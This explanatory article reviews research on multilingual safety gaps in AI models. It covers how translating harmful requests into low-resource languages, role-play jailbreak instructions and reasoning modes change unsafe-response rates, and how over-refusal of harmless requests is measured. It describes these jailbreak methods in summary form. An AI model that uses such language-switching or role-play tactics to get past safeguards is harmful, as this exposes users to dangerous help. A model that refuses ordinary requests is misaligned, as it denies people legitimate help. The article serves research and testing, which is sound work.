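# Reasoning, personas and the safety gap between languages in AI models

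## What does it mean for reasoning and language to interact in a model's safety?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models further to answer questions usefully and to refuse requests for help with serious harm. How reliably a model refuses depends on the language. A model that refuses a dangerous question in English will sometimes answer the same question in Swahili or Bengali, a weakness that researchers have documented since 2023.

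Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies and users often instruct a model to answer in character, such as a tutor or a figure from a novel. Both practices can change how often the model refuses, and the change may be larger in one language than in another. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. If reasoning makes a model slightly less careful in English but much less careful in Swahili, English tests will understate the danger to Swahili speakers. English tests could also understate the benefit of reasoning, if it helps most in languages with the least safety training.

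### Safety training and its English bias

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, mostly from web pages, and picks up many languages and a good deal of dangerous knowledge. Safety training follows. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human labelling with a written set of principles. Developers also fine-tune models on examples of safe behaviour and employ red teams, testers who attack a model to find its failures.

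*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) describes a training set for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Each item contains a harmful request, a refusal marked as preferred and a harmful reply marked as rejected. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model's parameters to make the refusal more probable relative to the harmful reply. This does not guarantee that a model trained to refuse on English pairs will also refuse in Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues concluded that English pairs alone are not enough, although the evidence comes mainly from their 70-billion-parameter model. Their 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better in the lower-resource languages after English-only training than after training on all twelve languages.

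Most developers have English pairs. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that 113, or 78.5%, were entirely in English. Ten were entirely in Chinese, one each was in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French, and the remaining 16 combined English with other languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the language gap in the research was still growing. According to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, safety work outside English tends to come later than the model's language skills, with translated data, fewer human raters and less red teaming.

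Even multilingual datasets can contain little data for a particular language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 20,000 examples in 14 languages may contain only a few hundred prompts in one low-resource language, machine-translated and checked by one person. For both Hausa and Swahili, they found no material by native writers on self-harm or sexual content.

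In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attributed the safety gap between languages to the fact that a model learns its languages in pre-training, but later safety training does not cover them all properly.

### How researchers rank languages

Languages are called high-resource or low-resource according to how much text is available for training. This is usually measured by a language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the pre-training text for language models. Deng and colleagues, following earlier work, called a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Common Crawl produces these percentages with an automatic classifier, Compact Language Detector 2, which recognises 160 languages. The classifier reports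 up to three languages per document, but the published shares count only the first.

English is by far the most common language on the web. It was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, with Spanish next at 6.0%. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a web corpus of more than four billion non-English documents, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. Some of the imbalance comes from how the data is collected. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English, and asked speakers of other languages to send in web addresses.

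The tiers are less firm than their precise cut-offs suggest. Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource in 2023, yet *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts it in the medium tier using the same cut-offs. Swahili makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, but Onuoha and colleagues treat it as a middle case because it has more curated datasets than Hausa. Developers can also give a language plenty of attention despite its modest web presence. Korean (0.84%) and Arabic (0.65%) have smaller shares than Czech (1.15%) and Indonesian (1.10%), but *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, places Korean and Arabic in its top tier on the grounds that every leading laboratory trains and tests specifically for them.

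*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi et al., 2020) sorts languages into six classes by the amount of both raw text and labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task), rather than by web share alone. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reproduces the counts, with 2,191 languages in the bottom class and seven, including English and Japanese, in the top one. The ranking places Urdu in the fourth class from the bottom, with a "strong web presence", while the 2026 Common Crawl list classes it as low-resource. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore depends on which list the researchers used, so results for a named language are easier to compare between studies.

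### Reasoning elicitation and persona prompts

Reasoning elicitation is any method of making a model reason before it answers. The simplest is to add an instruction to the prompt, typically "think step by step". This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the reasoning appears as ordinary text in the reply.

A thinking mode makes reasoning before answering a built-in feature of the model. The model writes its reasoning in a block of text set off by special markers, then gives its final answer. On many models, a user or developer can switch the mode on or off.

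Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Trainers give it problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics or programming, have it attempt each one many times, and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to reason at length and in ways that tend to succeed. Most thinking modes work well because of this kind of training, so a single model may combine a switch that turns thinking on, a trained habit of reasoning and an instruction from the user.

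The thinking trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, and the thinking language is the language of that text. A user may ask a question in Korean, and the model may write its trace in English and then answer in Korean.

The method used to turn reasoning on or off affects what an experiment can show. A switch gives the cleanest comparison because the same parameters answer the same requests twice, though developers may have trained the model on different examples for each setting. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four models with and without a thinking block in this way. An instruction to think adds words to the prompt, and those words, or the language they are in, may have their own effect. Comparing a reasoning model with the plain model it was trained from is even less controlled, because the extra training may have weakened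 the earlier safety training. A higher unsafe rate would then be weak evidence about the effect of thinking itself.

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a given character or role, such as a ship's captain or a strict schoolteacher. It doesn't set how long the model reasons before answering, so a careful study varies the persona and the reasoning separately. Real attacks can mix role-play with other instructions. Deng and colleagues imitated an ill-meaning user by taking a popular malicious instruction from a public website, and that instruction combined role-play with explicit orders to bypass safety rules. Its effect is therefore roughly an upper bound on what the role-play contributed.

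### Measuring safety: harmful answers and needless refusals

The main measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Many researchers call it the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety training. The language safety gap is the difference between the unsafe response rates in English and another language on matched requests.

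Testing a model on the same requests in different languages requires translation. Deng and colleagues built the MultiJail test set from 315 harmful requests in English. Of these, 15 come from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 are the first sentences of red-team dialogues collected by Anthropic. Native speakers translated every request into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). Other native speakers then checked a random portion, with a target pass rate above 97%. The full set has 3,150 items, including the English originals. Each Javanese item asks for the same thing as its English counterpart, so a higher rate of unsafe answers in Javanese cannot come from more harmful requests. The set's weakness is that every request was first written in English, and Lemofouet and colleagues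 report that translated benchmarks of this sort miss harms rooted in local culture.

A person or a program must then judge the answers. Deng and colleagues translated them into English and sorted them into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). People did the sorting in a pilot study, and GPT-4's labels agreed closely with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the researchers used GPT-4 for the main experiment. Krasnodębska and colleagues used two safety classifiers and a third model to settle disagreements. Ri and colleagues used four classifiers, which judged the final answer and ignored the thinking trace. Because a rate of 10% under one judge may be 15% under another, comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

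The invalid label matters more here than in English-only research. Because the unsafe response rate counts unsafe answers among all answers, a model that produces gibberish in Javanese looks safer than it would if it were fluent. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) raises a related problem, that erratic text in weakly covered languages mixes up safety with basic grammatical failure. If thinking helps a model understand Javanese, some of the gibberish will become fluent refusals and some will become fluent harmful answers. The unsafe response rate can then rise even though the model has become no worse at telling right from wrong. A study that reports only this rate cannot rule that out.

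A low unsafe response rate means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests a model refuses, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe response rate of zero. Ri and colleagues measured both rates for several safety methods. One method, applied to Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B, cut compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% on a deliberately hard test, but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another had the opposite effect on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, lowering over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% and raising compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%. In both cases, much of the change was in the model's general willingness to answer.

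A model might close its safety gap in Swahili by refusing more Swahili requests in general, including ordinary questions about medicines. MultiJail contains no harmless requests, so a study that uses it also needs a matched set of them in the same languages to detect this.

### The two-by-two design

To find an interaction between thinking and language, a researcher needs at least four measurements: English without thinking, English with thinking, another language without thinking, and that language with thinking. The requests, the model and the judge stay the same. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

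| Unsafe response rate (invented) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 4% | +2 points; odds × 2.04 |
| Swahili | 20% | 35% | +15 points; odds × 2.15 |
| Gap in points | 18 | 31 | +13 points |
| Swahili rate ÷ English rate | 10 | 8.75 | × 0.875 |

In percentage points, the interaction is the effect of thinking in Swahili minus its effect in English:

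(35 − 20) − (4 − 2) = 13 points.

The order of subtraction doesn't matter. The gap with thinking minus the gap without it, 31 − 18, is also 13, so "thinking does more damage in Swahili" and "the language gap is wider when the model thinks" are the same finding.

Measured as a ratio, the gap between the two languages shrinks instead of growing. Swahili users were ten times as likely as English users to get a harmful answer when the model didn't think first, and 8.75 times as likely when it did. The ratio fell because thinking doubled the English rate but multiplied the Swahili rate by only 1.75.

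A third way to measure the effect is in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% rate has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Thinking multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by 2.04 in English and by 2.15 in Swahili, which is nearly the same effect. Whether thinking and language compound each other in this example therefore depends on the scale, because they do in percentage points, barely do in odds, and don't in ratios.

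Published figures can show the same pattern. When Deng and colleagues put their malicious instruction before the requests, GPT-4's unsafe response rate rose from 0.95% to 28.25% in English and from 5.96% to 40.71% on average in the nine other languages. The gap grew from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 6.3 to 1.4, and the odds ratio (the odds in the other languages divided by the odds in English) fell from 6.6 to 1.7. A writer could accurately report that the attack more than doubled the language gap, using the difference, or that it nearly erased it, using either ratio.

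Each scale suits some purpose. Percentage points show how much harm is added. Out of every thousand harmful requests, thinking in the invented example adds 20 harmful answers in English and 150 in Swahili, and someone deciding whether to release the model in East Africa should care about the 150. Ratios express relative risk, but the conclusion can change depending on whether one counts safe or unsafe answers. The English safe rate in the example is 1.23 times the Swahili rate before thinking (98% against 80%) and 1.48 times afterwards (96% against 65%), so by that ratio the gap between the languages has widened. Comparing odds leads to the same conclusion whichever answers one counts, and logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds. A regression can therefore have a negligible interaction term even when the gap has grown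 by 13 percentage points, as it has in this example.

The scale also matters when nobody has run all four conditions. One study may measure the language gap without thinking, and another may measure the effect of thinking on English prompts. Together they fill three cells of the table, and the fourth has to be estimated from an assumption. With the invented figures of 2%, 20% and 4%, the estimate for Swahili with thinking is 22% if the effects add in percentage points, 40% if they multiply, and 34% if the odds ratio is constant. Finding out which estimate is right requires measuring the fourth cell.

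Some interactions appear on any scale. If thinking lowered the English rate from 2% to 1% but raised the Swahili rate from 20% to 25%, it would help in English and harm in Swahili whether the change was measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. A reversal like this is the strongest evidence of an interaction that a two-by-two experiment can produce.

### Floors and ceilings

Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so an effect can look small near either limit. A treatment that doubles the odds of an unsafe answer everywhere would raise the rate from 2% to 3.9%, from 20% to 33%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to just under 95%. Measured in percentage points, the same treatment looks almost harmless when the starting rate is very low, severe when it is near the middle, and mild when it is very high.

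Safety tests often find few or no unsafe answers in English, which makes it hard to compare the effect of reasoning across languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in which 75 English requests drew no unsafe answers and 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35, or 9.3%. The true English rate could still be almost 5%, according to the paper's interval formula applied to all 75 requests. If reasoning halved the risk in every language, the observed English rate would stay at zero while the rate in the other languages fell from about 9% to about 5%, which could wrongly suggest that reasoning helps only outside English. If reasoning instead cut the risk by nine tenths in English and by half in Swahili, the test would not detect the larger improvement in English. Comparing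 relative reductions would not solve the problem, because calculating one for English would mean dividing by an observed rate of zero.

A ceiling has the opposite effect. If a persona prompt takes English from 40% to 80%, it can add at most 5 points in a language already at 95%. We could not tell from the smaller rise whether the persona influences the model less in that language.

Researchers can avoid the floor by using harder tests. Ri and colleagues left out the standard tests because their models had nearly saturated them, and used more difficult ones. But Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harder requests from the start, so its compliance rate could rise by only about 13 points. The best test for an interaction puts all four cells somewhere in the middle, which is hard to arrange when the study is about languages that start far apart.

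Low rates are also hard to measure with small samples. GPT-4's 0.95% in English is three unsafe answers out of 315 requests. One more would have cut the ratio between the other languages and English by a quarter. In the invented example, with 315 requests in each cell and each cell treated as a separate sample, the 13-point interaction has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 20 points. The interaction in odds is 2.15 divided by 2.04, or 1.05, with an interval of about 0.4 to 3. Such an experiment would show that the gap had widened in points, but not whether thinking multiplies the odds more in Swahili or in English. More than half of the uncertainty about the odds comes from English without thinking, the cell with the fewest unsafe answers.

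## How much less safe are models outside English?

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Two papers from October 2023 showed that a harmful request with no added trick could fail in English and succeed in another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English, and human annotators sorted them into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. In English, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the instructions (0.96%). With low-resource languages, the figure was 79%.

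The 79% is a pooled figure that counts an instruction as successful if it drew a harmful answer in any of four languages, so GPT-4 had four chances to fail. The individual rates were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. Their average, 35%, is the fairer figure to compare with English. A fair comparison for the 79% is the pooled rate for Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi, which was 11%.

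Many of GPT-4's replies were unclear, meaning they were neither harmful answers nor refusals. Some only translated the request into English or named its language. Unclear replies ranged from 12% of the total in Scots Gaelic to 67% in Hmong. Without them, 86% of the Hmong replies were harmful, compared with 76% of the Zulu replies. Hmong had a lower harmful rate than Zulu across all replies mostly because GPT-4 was worse at Hmong.

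Deng and colleagues gave MultiJail's human-translated requests to ChatGPT and to the same version of GPT-4. In English, both models gave unsafe responses less than 1% of the time. ChatGPT's unsafe response rate averaged 4.3% in the other high-resource languages and 14.9% in the low-resource ones, while GPT-4's averaged 3.6% and 10.2%. The often-repeated finding that models are about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages comes from comparing these averages, which exclude English. Compared with English, the low-resource rate was more than 20 times as high for ChatGPT and about 11 times as high for GPT-4, although both English rates are based on only a few unsafe answers.

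GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses in Bengali was similar in both papers, 12.7% in MultiJail and 13.3% in Yong and colleagues' paper, even though they used different requests, translations and judges.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model's unsafe response rate depends on how well it resists harmful requests in general, how hard the requests are, how well it handles the language, and how translation changed each request. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these influences with item response theory, a family of statistical models. These models are widely used in educational testing to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the test-taker is a language model, the questions are MultiJail's requests, and a correct answer is a safe one.

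The Stanford team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones. They ran most at several levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 MultiJail items ten times, for about 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 scored the responses for safety, and two human evaluators who checked 300 of them agreed with its safe-or-unsafe ratings 93% and 97% of the time.

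The equation gives the probability that a configuration answers a request safely in a given language:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes 95%. The first bracket holds the model's ability and the second the task's difficulty.

| Parameter | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | configuration | general resistance to harmful requests |
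| δ (delta) | configuration and language | how much more or less resistant it is in this language than in English |
| β (beta) | request | how hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | language | difficulty the language adds to every request, for every model |
| τ (tau) | request and language | difficulty peculiar to this request in this language |
| α (alpha) | request | how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

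English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. The language gap for one model and one request is the log-odds of a safe answer in another language minus the log-odds in English, which equals α × (δ − γ − τ). In an invented example, α is 2, θ is 1.5 and β is 0, so the model answers safely 95% of the time in English. If δ is −0.25 and γ is 0.25 in Swahili, it answers safely 88% of the time in Swahili. For a request that is especially hard in Swahili, with a τ of 1, the rate drops to 50%.

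The responses alone don't determine how to divide a gap among δ, γ and τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values are small and a few are large. In simulations built to resemble their data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were requests whose difficulty did vary by language. The estimates of δ, γ and τ depend on these assumptions, so the raw rates are firmer evidence about which language is less safe for a given model.

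Given one safe and one unsafe response that it had not seen, the fitted equation rated the safe one more likely to be safe 94% of the time. Predictions based only on the language of the request would have been right 53% of the time, where chance is 50%, and predictions based only on the model 70%. When the researchers fitted the equation without one of the languages and tested it on that language, it was still right 87.5% of the time. Most of what decides whether a response is safe is therefore the same across languages.

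### Models that are least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe response rate of all ten languages. If language made no difference, we would expect this in about one configuration in ten. Configurations of the same model are not independent, but the share is similar when each model counts once (6 of 16). The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones.

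The reversal is large for Grok, whose unsafe response rate averaged 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Both its reasoning and non-reasoning versions had a higher rate in English than in Bengali. For DeepSeek, the reversal involves far fewer answers, since the overall unsafe response rate was only about 3%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a machine-translated benchmark, with 53 of the configurations. English again came out worst in 22, but eight GPT configurations had taken the place of eight Grok ones in that group. The reversal is evidently not limited to MultiJail or Grok, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

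Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the gap in *TukaBench* with different requests, different languages and a different judge. They put harmful requests directly to 16 models in English and in African languages, and GPT-4.1 labelled the answers. Six of the models gave harmful answers more often in English than on average across Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba. These were all three Grok models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-3.5. DeepSeek gave harmful answers less often in English (11.4%) than in the African languages (18.5%).

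Some of these models are safer outside English because they refuse more requests. Grok 4, for example, refused 72% of the requests in English and 79% in the African languages. GPT-3.5's harmful answers also fell slightly, from 40% in English to 38% in the African languages, but its refusals fell from 56% to 18%. Most of its other answers in the African languages missed the point of the request.

### Answers that are neither harmful nor refusals

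Akinode and colleagues counted such off-target answers separately, as deflections. Averaged over the 16 models, harmful answers rose from 16% in English to 17% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 78% to 63% and deflections rose from 6% to 20%. The gap between languages is therefore about 1 point when measured by harmful answers alone, but 15 points when measured by refusals alone.

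The difference is even wider in Somali. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, then 50 harmless requests in Somali to see whether the models could use the language at all.

| Model | Refused, English → Somali | Harmful answer, English → Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
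| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 7% | 0% → 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% → 5% | 17% → 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% → 25% | 4% → 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% → 60% | 0% → 10% | 30% | 32% |

In Somali, refusals fell by 40 to 93 points. Harmful answers rose for two models, stayed level for Qwen and fell by 13 points for Aya-23, whose developer does not list Somali among its supported languages. Even the answers labelled harmful were often of little use. Dahir checked all 30 harmful answers in Somali and found that only nine were coherent. All nine came from Gemma, the only one of the four models that was fairly good at Somali. A model that wrote better Somali than Gemma but had the same refusal rate would be more dangerous than any of the other three.

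When a model doesn't understand requests in another language, it can even appear safer in that language than in English. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, more than half of them newly written around Nigerian situations. For a sample of 120 answers per model and language, native speakers judged separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

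Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, gave harmful answers to 60% of the English requests and 25% of the Yoruba ones. Annotators marked only 28% of the Yoruba requests as understood, against 68% of the English ones, and the model refused none of the Yoruba requests. Dividing harmful answers by understood requests gives 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba, which suggests that the whole 35-point gap came from the model failing to understand requests. The division is rough, because an annotator could mark an answer as harmful without marking the request as understood.

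Other models in the same test showed a safety gap that failure to understand the requests cannot explain. GPT-4o Mini's refusals fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the requests in Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English, yet its harmful answers rose from 13% to 28%. That 15-point rise has a margin of error of about 10 points, given the sample size. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood over 90% of the requests in each language and was slightly safer in Yoruba, where 6% of its answers were harmful, than in English, where 13% were.

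The comprehension scores also call for some caution. GPT-4o Mini scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba, which cannot reflect its real command of the two languages. Its refusals in English probably explain the lower English score, if annotators often marked a bare refusal as showing no understanding.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether incomprehension could also explain Grok's reversal. They had GPT-4.1 mini search Grok's responses for signs of it, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the question. It flagged 2.2% of the responses across Bengali, Javanese and Swahili, and 4% in Javanese alone. Excluding these responses changed the unsafe response rates by less than a percentage point and left English 6 to 10 points above the other three languages. The audit counted every refusal as genuine, so it would miss cases where the model recognised one alarming word and refused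 without understanding the rest, but visible confusion is far too rare to explain the difference.

### Judges with a weak grasp of the language

GPT-4.1, the judge, may perform poorly in the same languages as the model it is judging. Three native speakers per language labelled a subset of the TukaBench answers, and GPT-4.1 matched their majority verdict 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The native speakers marked 26% of GPT-5.2's answers as harmful on the 50 requests they examined, while GPT-4.1 had marked 9% across the full set of African-language requests. Some of that difference may come from the choice of requests. Akinode and colleagues did not collect matching human labels for English, so the true gap could be wider than the one-point gap in their averages.

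### Mistranslation and borrowed requests

MultiJail's translations are less reliable than its 97% target pass rate implies. Native speakers recruited by Zhang and colleagues rated 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali items and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, 11% in all. In one Bengali item, a request about stealing a car was mistranslated as a question about warming one up. The judge scored 57% of the answers to it as unsafe, so a translation error looked like a severe safety failure in Bengali. In another, illegal drugs were mistranslated as medicines.

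These errors matter most for individual items. Across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. But τ measures only how a request departs from the norm for its language, so if translation made every Bengali request slightly less natural or less threatening, the effect would appear in γ instead. Such a general softening would make all models look safer outside English and could produce a reversal in a model with no real gap. It could not easily explain why Grok reversed on MultiJail and GPT did not, since both received the same translations.

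Even when a translation is accurate, a concept or framing may not carry over to the other language. Native speakers found this problem in 12 of the 30 items they examined, all of which had a perfect translation score and an extreme τ. One example was a reference to American Social Security numbers. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 original English requests as harmless or mostly harmless, so some answers that count as unsafe may be reasonable.

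The measured gap may depend more on where the requests come from than on how well they are translated. TukaBench includes 100 translated requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used English benchmark. It also includes 343 requests that data collectors in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers then translated and adapted to local settings. The table gives unsafe response rates for five of the models, with an average over seven African languages.

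| Model | JailbreakBench: English | JailbreakBench: African | Gap | Nigerian-written: English | Nigerian-written: African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 2.9% | +1.9 | 9.3% | 12.7% | +3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% | +2.4 | 19.8% | 12.2% | −7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 32.1% | +30.1 | 22.7% | 29.7% | +7.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10.0% | 8.0% | −2.0 | 23.6% | 16.9% | −6.7 |
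| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0% | 19.3% | +19.3 | 22.2% | 19.8% | −2.4 |

DeepSeek's 19-point gap between English and African languages on the borrowed requests disappears on the Nigerian ones. Its refusal rate in African languages is nearly the same on both sets, but in English it refused every borrowed request and failed to refuse more than a fifth of the Nigerian ones. Dahir suggests that models may have seen well-known English benchmarks, or close paraphrases, during safety training, but almost certainly not their Somali translations. If so, some of the measured language gap comes from how familiar the requests are.

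Another possible reason is that the collectors used GPT-5.2 to weed out requests it easily refused, which favours requests that get past English safeguards. But the English rates also rose on another 100 requests, which translators adapted from JailbreakBench to African settings without using that filter. DeepSeek's rate went from 0% to 12% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 2% to 11%.

### How general is the gap?

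The broadest human-labelled comparison outside Africa found a modest gap. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which Singapore's AI safety institute led with eight partners, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions.

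Human annotators judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. On privacy, English scored lower than other languages, falling below the best of them by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The annotators tested Cantonese on a smaller set of requests. When only one of the Cantonese and English answers to a request was acceptable, it was equally likely to be either one.

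An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so these numbers are not unsafe response rates. Incoherent text, which was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, could count against a model instead of making it look safe. The results come from a single run per language on two models, and the prompts included some attacks as well as plain requests.

Lemofouet and colleagues concluded from their review that a multilingual safety gap persists. The 2026 tests in African languages strongly support this for refusals, which were less frequent than in English for all four models in Somali, all six in both Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and 14 of the 16 in TukaBench. The evidence is weaker for harmful answers, which were more frequent than in English for two of the four models in Somali, two of six in Yoruba, four of six in Nigerian Pidgin and ten of 16 in TukaBench. Given these tests and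 the Stanford results, English shouldn't be assumed to be the safest language, and the direction of the gap has to be measured for each model.

The gap is widest in languages where a model is fluent enough to answer but has not learned to refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of the JailbreakBench requests in English and 58% in Yoruba. Newer models tend to do better. On the same requests, the average rate of harmful answers across seven African languages fell from 15% for GPT-4o to 3% for GPT-5.2. But as models get better at a language, confused answers can also become harmful ones. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, off-target answers to the Nigerian-written requests in Amharic fell from 50% to 27%, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%.

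## Which language do reasoning models think in?

If a model thinks in English about Swahili requests, an experiment that compares its responses with and without thinking changes both whether the model reasons and which language it works in. Any rise in refusals could then come from the reasoning itself or from the switch to English, the language of most safety training.

A reasoning trace is only the visible part of a model's reasoning. The model produces each word by passing long lists of numbers through dozens of layers, and this hidden computation may lean towards English, the user's language or no language at all. Researchers have to infer which, because they can't read the computation directly as they can the trace.

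### English and Chinese by default

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked eight open reasoning models to think in the language of the question. Six were smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its large model, R1, and two were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The researchers used a language classifier to measure the share of sentences in each trace that were in the requested language. On MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no model asked to think in Bengali or Yoruba wrote more than 20% of its sentences in that language. The models mostly used English instead, and less often Chinese.

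They also ignored requests to think in languages with plenty of training text. Both Qwen3 models wrote about 1% of their sentences in German, French or Spanish when asked to think in that language, compared with 67% and 81% for Chinese.

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the same DeepSeek models, the 32-billion-parameter version, on harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The table compares the model's AIME results with those from Zhao and colleagues' two tests, MMMLU and the school maths benchmark MGSM. In every case, the model had instructions to think in the language of the question. Qi and colleagues classified traces with a different tool from Zhao and colleagues, so small differences between the columns mean little.

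| Language | Thinking in it on AIME | On MMMLU | On MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| Chinese | 91% | 88% | 92% |
| Spanish | 78% | 38% | 95% |
| French | 3% | 5% | 97% |
| Japanese | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Bengali | 98% | 17% | 78% |
| Swahili | 25% | 40% | 84% |

The amount of text available in a language does not predict these results well. On AIME, the model nearly always thought in Bengali when asked to and almost never in French. The full-sized R1, with 671 billion parameters, also failed to think in French. The wording of the instruction may have contributed, since GPT-4o mini translated it separately into each language. When the model didn't comply on AIME, it thought in English or Chinese. It used English for 97% of the French requests and 75% of the Swahili ones, and Chinese for 80% of the Japanese ones.

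The task matters just as much. On school maths, the model complied at least 78% of the time in every language in the table. Qi and colleagues attribute larger models' higher compliance on this benchmark to its easier questions. A model's compliance rate therefore applies to the kind of task tested. Neither team used harmful requests, so a safety study has to check which language its own models' reasoning traces are in.

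Qi and colleagues report that the model thought in the requested language 46% of the time on AIME, but this average covers every pairing of eleven question languages with eleven thinking languages, including German questions with an instruction to think in Thai. When the two languages match, as they would for most users, the paper's detailed figures average 67%.

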